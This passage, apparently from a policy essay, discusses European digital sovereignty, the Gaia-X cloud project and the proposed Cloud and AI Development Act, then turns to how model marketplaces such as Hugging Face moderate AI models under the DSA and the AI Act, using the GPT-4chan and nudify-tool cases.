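Pohle and Thiel are wary of governments using this language. Policymakers often treat people as consumers of digital services rather than citizens, and a promise to protect users can hide a security measure that restricts their privacy. The different claims can also conflict. Storing messages in Germany may keep them from an American agency while making them easier for German police to obtain.

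### What became of Gaia-X

Gaia-X did not produce a European cloud. After seven years it had no data centre and sold no cloud services, according to Soldavini, in *Europe’s big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*. Its association has more than 300 members, including American cloud companies, and writes rules for "data spaces", in which companies share data. Firms in Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and elsewhere run clearing houses that check participants' identity and compliance.

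Francesco Bonfiglio, a former chief executive of Gaia-X, described what went wrong in an AI Now Institute interview, *Why Europe’s Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*. Some members wanted a European giant, others a lobby for restrictions on American companies, and others a body that set compulsory standards. The Commission never clearly defined digital sovereignty. Bonfiglio defends the decision to admit foreign companies, which he says competition rules required, but he thinks lobbies inside and outside the association weakened its requirements. He has an obvious interest in blaming others, though his account of the confusion matches independent research. *The Discursive Struggle for Digital Sovereignty* (Adler-Nissen and Eggeling, 2024) found six conceptions of digital sovereignty in the project, spread across security, the economy and rights.

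Bonfiglio says European providers' share of the cloud market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. The Commission's figures show a fall from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% by 2022. In both sets of figures the decline began before Gaia-X existed, so it shows how large the problem was but is weak evidence of how the project performed.

Germany's economics ministry has defended Gaia-X, crediting the projects it funded with high market potential, as heise online's *Ministry* reports. When berthub.eu's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* called for the whole effort to end, the organisation replied that it had never planned "An EU Cloud". The reply is partly right, since the 2019 plan already relied on a common standard for existing providers. But the standard was supposed to help those providers compete with American companies, and it does not help them if American companies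 can also meet it. Musiani (2025), in *Reassessing “infrastructuring digital sovereignty”*, notes that the French technology group Thales has fallen back on partnerships with Google and Microsoft.

### A slogan or a legal concept?

Pohle and Thiel conclude that digital sovereignty is a discursive practice more than a legal or organisational concept. People use the term to justify a policy, win allies or claim authority, and it usually expresses an aspiration rather than describing powers a state already has. No court could have ruled in 2020 on whether Germany was digitally sovereign. The vagueness is useful because it lets parties that disagree about nearly everything support the term.

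*From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Santaniello 2024) applies this approach to the history of internet governance. It uses the political scientist Maarten Hajer's idea of a discourse coalition, a set of actors who tell the same story about a problem even if their interests differ. A coalition has won when its story becomes the normal way of thinking and organisations start to work by it. The multistakeholder story achieved this after 2000. Pohle and Santaniello find that the sovereignty story increasingly challenges it, even in democracies that still officially support the older model. They think a new order could emerge, with some developments favouring it and others working against it.

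The method explains well why a vague term spreads, but it is less good at explaining results. Almost everyone in European politics supported the story behind Gaia-X, but there is still no data centre. Musiani argues that researchers should study how people build, fund and maintain infrastructure as well as what they say about it.

Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), in *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty*, treat the term's vagueness as a problem to fix. EU institutions speak of "establishing", "retaining" and "defending" digital sovereignty, which cannot all be right, and nobody can measure progress towards an undefined goal. Roberts and his colleagues, most of them at Oxford, define digital sovereignty as "a form of legitimate, controlling authority" over things such as data, software and standards. Control comes in degrees, and several bodies can share it. The researchers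 judge legitimacy by the same three tests of input, process and results that Iglesias Keller and Haggart used for platforms.

They then collected 180 web pages on which the Commission, Council or Parliament had used the term in the year to March 2021, and assessed the policies mentioned there. EU law helped to set conditions on data leaving Europe. It did less to make European companies competitive or to regulate the private sector, though this was before the DSA. One of the policies, a 2018 regulation, stops member states from requiring companies to keep non-personal data inside the country. European sovereignty here meant taking a power away from national governments, which tends to be hidden in slogans about "Europe" deciding for itself.

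### The case against

Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, rejects digital sovereignty altogether. His article *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) connects different ideas of sovereignty with the interests of the United States, Russia and China, and proposes that governments treat cyberspace as a global commons. He replies to a critic, Johannes Thumfart, in the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). For Mueller, a state has exclusive control of legitimate force in a territory. Cyberspace, in his view, consists of software, protocols that nobody owns, networks run by many operators, and addresses that non-state bodies administer. None of this is territorial, so he compares it to the high seas.

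Mueller accepts that states could impose borders on this system, but he thinks this would be an economic and technical disaster because it would cut off trade, science and conversation between countries. He also objects to scholars who call sovereignty "constructed" without asking why states claim it now and what they want.

Pohle's account of Europe's dependencies offers at least an answer to that question. The commons argument is strong against Schengen Routing and Chinese-style filtering, but weaker where companies are concerned. Pohle points out that open protocols are of little use when most people reach the internet through a few closed platforms, and a data centre, unlike a protocol, is on some state's territory. Mueller also believes that the internet's own institutions respond to users better than governments could, which is hard to reconcile with Hofmann's description of ICANN's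 board. But he warns that Europeans who make the language of sovereignty respectable will share the blame if the world becomes less liberal. Pohle similarly doubts that a word people associate with control and authority can convey a vision of human rights and democracy.

Pohle and Thiel warn that strengthening digital sovereignty often means building infrastructure that a state can use to control or manipulate its own people. They therefore reject the common argument that democratic governments need only bring large companies under their authority. They argue that citizens also need procedures for questioning and controlling what governments do with that authority.

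### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which Parliament and the Council must approve before it becomes law. The act would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by lawyers and advisers at the firm Covington, describes the main conditions.

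| Level | What a cloud provider would have to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU. If foreign-controlled, it has no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government. |
| 2 | All staff and equipment that run the service are in the EU. If foreign-controlled, it has protected data and service from foreign access, sanctions and trade controls. |
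| 3 | Its owners are in the EU, or in a country that the Commission has recognised as meeting certain conditions. |
| 4 | No foreign owner controls it, without exception, and nobody abroad controls how its software develops. |

Nearly every provider that sells to public bodies would have to meet level 1. Member states would use risk assessments to decide which services in fields such as health, energy and policing need a higher level.

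The proposal best serves the state's claim to autonomy. It addresses the fear of foreign spying that Snowden raised and the fear that a foreign government could order a company to cut off a European ministry or hospital. But the protection would be uneven, because two governments could assess the same service differently.

The Act also serves the economic claim. It would reserve some public contracts for European-owned providers and those from recognised countries, whereas Gaia-X offered a standard but had no such means of securing customers. In other tenders, authorities would give credit for a bidder's contribution to European technology, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. On the supply side, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives the aim as tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years. Each member state would designate at least one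 zone where permits take no more than 12 months. American companies could build in these zones too, so Europe could triple its capacity without becoming much less dependent on them. Inside Global Tech adds that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need. Covington, which publishes the blog, advises technology companies affected by such rules, but the concern is plausible.

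Individuals would gain the least from the proposal, though they would benefit indirectly if a foreign agency could no longer reach their medical records. The proposal comes closest to the activists' idea of sovereignty in its "open source first" principle, under which public bodies would encourage the use of openly licensed software and share their own, but this gives choices to administrations rather than users. The main measures do not teach people to understand the technology or give them a say in where a hospital keeps their data. Storing data in Europe also does not limit what European authorities do with it, so the GDPR and national law must do that.

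In March 2026, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2026) had promised a harmonised definition of sovereign cloud and AI services. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted the uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in the proposal's 129 pages and found none that defined the term. Officials could still use the four levels much as they would use a definition, for example to check whether a provider meets level 3. If the Act passes, sovereignty will become a legal test in at least one field, and Pohle and Thiel's thesis will fit the present less well than it fit 2020.

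Their demand for accountability would then apply to specific Commission decisions. The Commission could use secondary legislation to decide which foreign countries qualify for level 3, set levels for certain public activities, and require risk assessments from companies in some sectors. These choices would determine who may run essential public services, and the Commission would make them after the main parliamentary debate.

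## What does this research imply for regulating AI systems?

Most of the research described so far concerns social networks. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) extends the study of content moderation to platforms where users upload, share and download AI models. Gorwa was then at the WZB, and Michael Veale, a scholar of technology law, was at University College London. Their article, published in a law journal in 2024, examines Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind; GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code; and Civitai, which specialises in image generators.

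### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can read a Facebook post and compare it with the law, but nobody can open an AI model's file and see what the model will produce. The file consists of numbers, often billions of them, which a developer has adjusted by training the model on examples.

Gorwa and Veale describe two ways a model can contain content. It may memorise a passage or picture from its training data and reproduce it almost unchanged when a user enters the right prompt. It may also reconstruct the meaning of something it does not hold word for word. For instance, a chatbot that has never processed a particular bomb-making manual might still assemble equivalent instructions from other texts.

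This undermines some of the usual methods of moderation. Platforms find copies of known illegal images by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but a little extra training changes the numbers in a model and therefore its fingerprint. A moderator has to run the model and try prompts, and harmless results don't rule out harmful ones from other prompts.

A model is also a tool with many uses. Software that changes the clothes in a fashion photograph may be able to remove them from a picture of a classmate. The law often deals with such tools by punishing the people who misuse them, but a host usually cannot see what happens to a model once someone has downloaded it.

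### Three grounds for acting

According to Gorwa and Veale, a host could justify restricting a model on the basis of its intended, realised or potential use. Each of these grounds resembles a familiar legal standard.

Intended use means the model's purpose, as inferred from its name, description or training data. This resembles a legal test of intent. It would cover a model that its uploader advertises for digitally undressing strangers, but perhaps not the same model labelled "for research only".

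Realised use means harm that people have done with the model. It parallels the knowledge standard in EU liability law. Evidence of this harm is hard to obtain, because much of it takes place on other people's computers and a fake image rarely shows which model made it.

Potential use, as a ground for removing a model, covers anything the model could do, regardless of what its uploader intended or whether anyone has been harmed. It resembles strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A host that applied this ground literally would have to remove nearly every capable model.

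### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by further training GPT-J, a freely available model, on three and a half years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan board known for racist abuse. Bots running the model then posted thousands of messages on the board without being labelled as bots, and Kilcher made a video about it.

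Hugging Face had no content policy that settled the matter. It first disabled the box on the model's page where visitors could try it, but left the file available. As criticism grew, it blocked downloads too. So the company improvised its response while the argument was under way, first making the model harder to use and then cutting off access.

Gorwa and Veale do not apply their three grounds to this case, but doing so is useful because the grounds lead to different conclusions. Under intended use, the decision depends on whether the host believes the uploader. Kilcher presented the model as research, yet he had deliberately trained it to imitate an abusive forum. Realised use gives the clearest reason to restrict the model, since Kilcher's video documented the bots at work, although they posted to a board already full of similar messages. Potential use also favours restriction, but GPT-J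 could produce hate speech with suitable prompts as well, and Hugging Face went on hosting it. Because both models could produce hate speech, the company had to consider how easily each did so in order to treat them differently.

The other two platforms faced similar choices over sexual images. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, but left general face-swapping software online. Civitai allowed models that imitate real people but banned sexual images of them. The ban is easy to enforce on pictures posted to the site, but very hard once a user downloads a model and makes images at home.

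### What a host can do

The industry has developed four kinds of response, which Gorwa and Veale consider important but limited. Some developers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but someone must then detect breaches and enforce the licence. Hosts and uploaders can restrict access, for example by requiring people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a model. Automated moderation can check the text and images that accompany a model more easily than the model's possible outputs. Companies can also draft their policies in public and invite comments, which gives users some say but does not provide the staff to apply the rules.

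Gorwa and Veale propose a standard pack of evidence for complaints, so that moderators can check what a model does without starting from scratch. They also propose outside expertise that hosts can share, since few companies can employ specialists in every subject from terrorism to medical advice.

The evidence pack is the better developed idea because it addresses a difficulty specific to models. A complaint that lists the exact model version, prompt, settings and result lets a moderator repeat the test. This works less well for child sexual abuse material, where producing the evidence may be a crime. Shared expertise would help small hosts most, but someone must pay for it. Expert advice on how dangerous a model is also doesn't settle how much danger a company should accept.

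Gorwa and Veale also acknowledge that both proposals are limited because people can download models from a platform and share them elsewhere. Copies of GPT-4chan remained available after Hugging Face blocked it. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find and run, so it can reduce harm. The case for moderation by hosts depends on how many of a model's users are casual, which download figures alone cannot establish.

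### The legal gap in 2023

When Gorwa and Veale wrote, EU law offered little guidance on model hosts. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, about a quarter of the threshold for the DSA's duties on systemic risk. That threshold also suits model hosts poorly, because one developer can download a model and build it into an app that reaches millions of people whom the host would not count.

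The AI Act, then still a draft, was written mainly for those who develop AI systems, put them on the market or use them professionally, and it gave marketplaces no clear role.

### The AI Act since then

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. It bans a few practices, sets detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, and requires certain systems to disclose that content comes from AI. A separate chapter places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots.

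In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
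| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed fields |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The adopted Act still has no category for a model marketplace. The nearest is "distributor", meaning someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available in the EU. But the Act's specific duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, and many uploads are models that someone must first turn into a working system. The Act also leaves the DSA's liability rules for hosts unchanged. The gap that Gorwa and Veale identified is narrower than in 2023 because the developers of many models now have duties, but the host's legal position remains unclear.

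The new bans come closest to addressing the problem the researchers studied. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not market a system intended to make the prohibited material, or one where this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards are missing. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. People who use a system professionally break the ban only if their purpose is to make the prohibited material.

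The ban has a counterpart to each of Gorwa and Veale's three grounds: what a system is for, what it could foreseeably do and what people have done with it. This similarity does not show that their article influenced lawmakers, since intent, knowledge and foreseeability are common legal ideas. But the ban's wording does suggest a workable form of the potential-use ground, in which a provider is responsible only for foreseeable results that it failed to take reasonable steps against.

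This test is harder to apply to open models. The listed safeguards include training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, but a skilled user can remove some of these from a downloaded copy. Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a provider releases its system, including whether it is open source. Developers are therefore not required to make impossible corrections to copies they no longer control, but there is less protection where developers have the least control.

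### Image tools on Hugging Face

A test by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, showed in July 2026 how much the host's role matters (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The researchers took the nine most popular image-editing tools among Hugging Face's Spaces, which are applications that run on the company's cloud service, and asked each to make a woman topless. Seven did so in response to a plain six-word prompt. Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

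The test of nine tools with one prompt showed that the safeguards were missing from the tools people were most likely to find, though it cannot show how many people make these images. Anyone could repeat the test, which is what Gorwa and Veale's evidence packs are meant to allow. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police's reporting service for online crime.

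The ban on "nudify" apps covers AI systems in general, and a Hugging Face Space that edits pictures on request appears to be one, so AI Forensics was only partly right to argue that the ban would miss such tools. Deciding who is responsible for the Space is harder. The provider may be an individual user who put a free model behind a simple web page, while Hugging Face supplies the computers and the audience. An authority could pursue that user and still find a copy of the tool on another account the next day.

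The DSA could fill part of this gap. Its definition of illegal content includes information that breaks the law because of the activity it relates to, such as the sale of a product. If offering a banned AI system meets that definition, anyone could report the Space, and Hugging Face would risk liability if it knew about the illegal content and did nothing. The host would then have a duty to respond to reports but would not be responsible for testing every upload in advance. This is an inference from the two laws, and the courts may read them differently.

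The same amendment is also relevant to the difficulty of collecting evidence about child abuse material. It lets people test a system for compliance with the ban where national law recognises a defence for such work. That could protect an authorised testing body, but probably not an ordinary user who wants to support a complaint.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The designation brings the DSA's heaviest duties, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No model host appears to have been designated so far.

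ChatGPT qualifies for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it can search the web, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of that function in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this. Both work at AWO, an agency that advises on technology policy, and they had argued for the designation since 2023.

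Even if it does not, they argue, the required risk assessment can be used to examine how the model is trained and how it chooses, ranks and cites sources. Outside researchers could also apply for internal data to study those choices. If the Commission reads the assessment duty more narrowly than they do, OpenAI might have to examine an answer that draws on a news site but not the same answer generated from the model's training alone, though few users would notice the difference.

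ChatGPT is in one respect easier to supervise than a model marketplace such as Hugging Face. OpenAI runs the service, so it can see how people use it and change the model for everyone at once. Hugging Face can do this only for what runs on its own servers. The DSA assigns its strictest duties by audience size, so it reaches a company that has this control but may miss a smaller host through which the same capabilities spread without such control.

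### What carries over from social media

Gorwa and Veale conclude that marketplaces could become a careful, fair and proportionate "regulatory access point", where one decision affects many users of a model, if they devoted more resources to the job. They do not claim that marketplaces can solve the problem alone.

*AI and Global Governance* (Veale, Matus and Gorwa, 2023) reviews research on who makes the rules for AI and by what means. It covers ethics councils, industry schemes, contracts and licences, technical standards, international agreements, and national laws that have effects abroad, and recommends asking who benefits from each arrangement. That question applies to the AI Act's technical standards, which are meant to give companies a recognised way to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU cited the delay when it postponed the Act's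 rules for high-risk systems. Whatever the reasons for the delay, the postponement gave companies that build these systems more time, while people subject to the systems' decisions wait longer for protection.

Other lessons are inferred from work on social networks. Iglesias Keller and her colleagues developed their argument about opinion power for platforms that rank other people's posts. A chatbot that selects a few sources and writes one answer could have similar influence, perhaps more, because the user sees fewer alternatives. How much its answers actually shape people's opinions is an empirical question.

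Germany's failed attempt to rely on voluntary promises in 2015 suggests caution about voluntary AI codes, but the comparison has limits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties that the Commission can enforce. Facebook faced no comparable duty when it joined the German task force. According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission's AI Office has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during cybersecurity tests.

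Gorwa's account of the power to regulate also needs adjusting for AI. In this account, governments gain power from having a market too big for companies to abandon. That power extends to OpenAI, which wants European customers, and to Hugging Face, but hardly to an anonymous person who uploads a model without being paid and can move it to another site. To reach such people, a government has to work through the hosts, payment services and app stores they still depend on.
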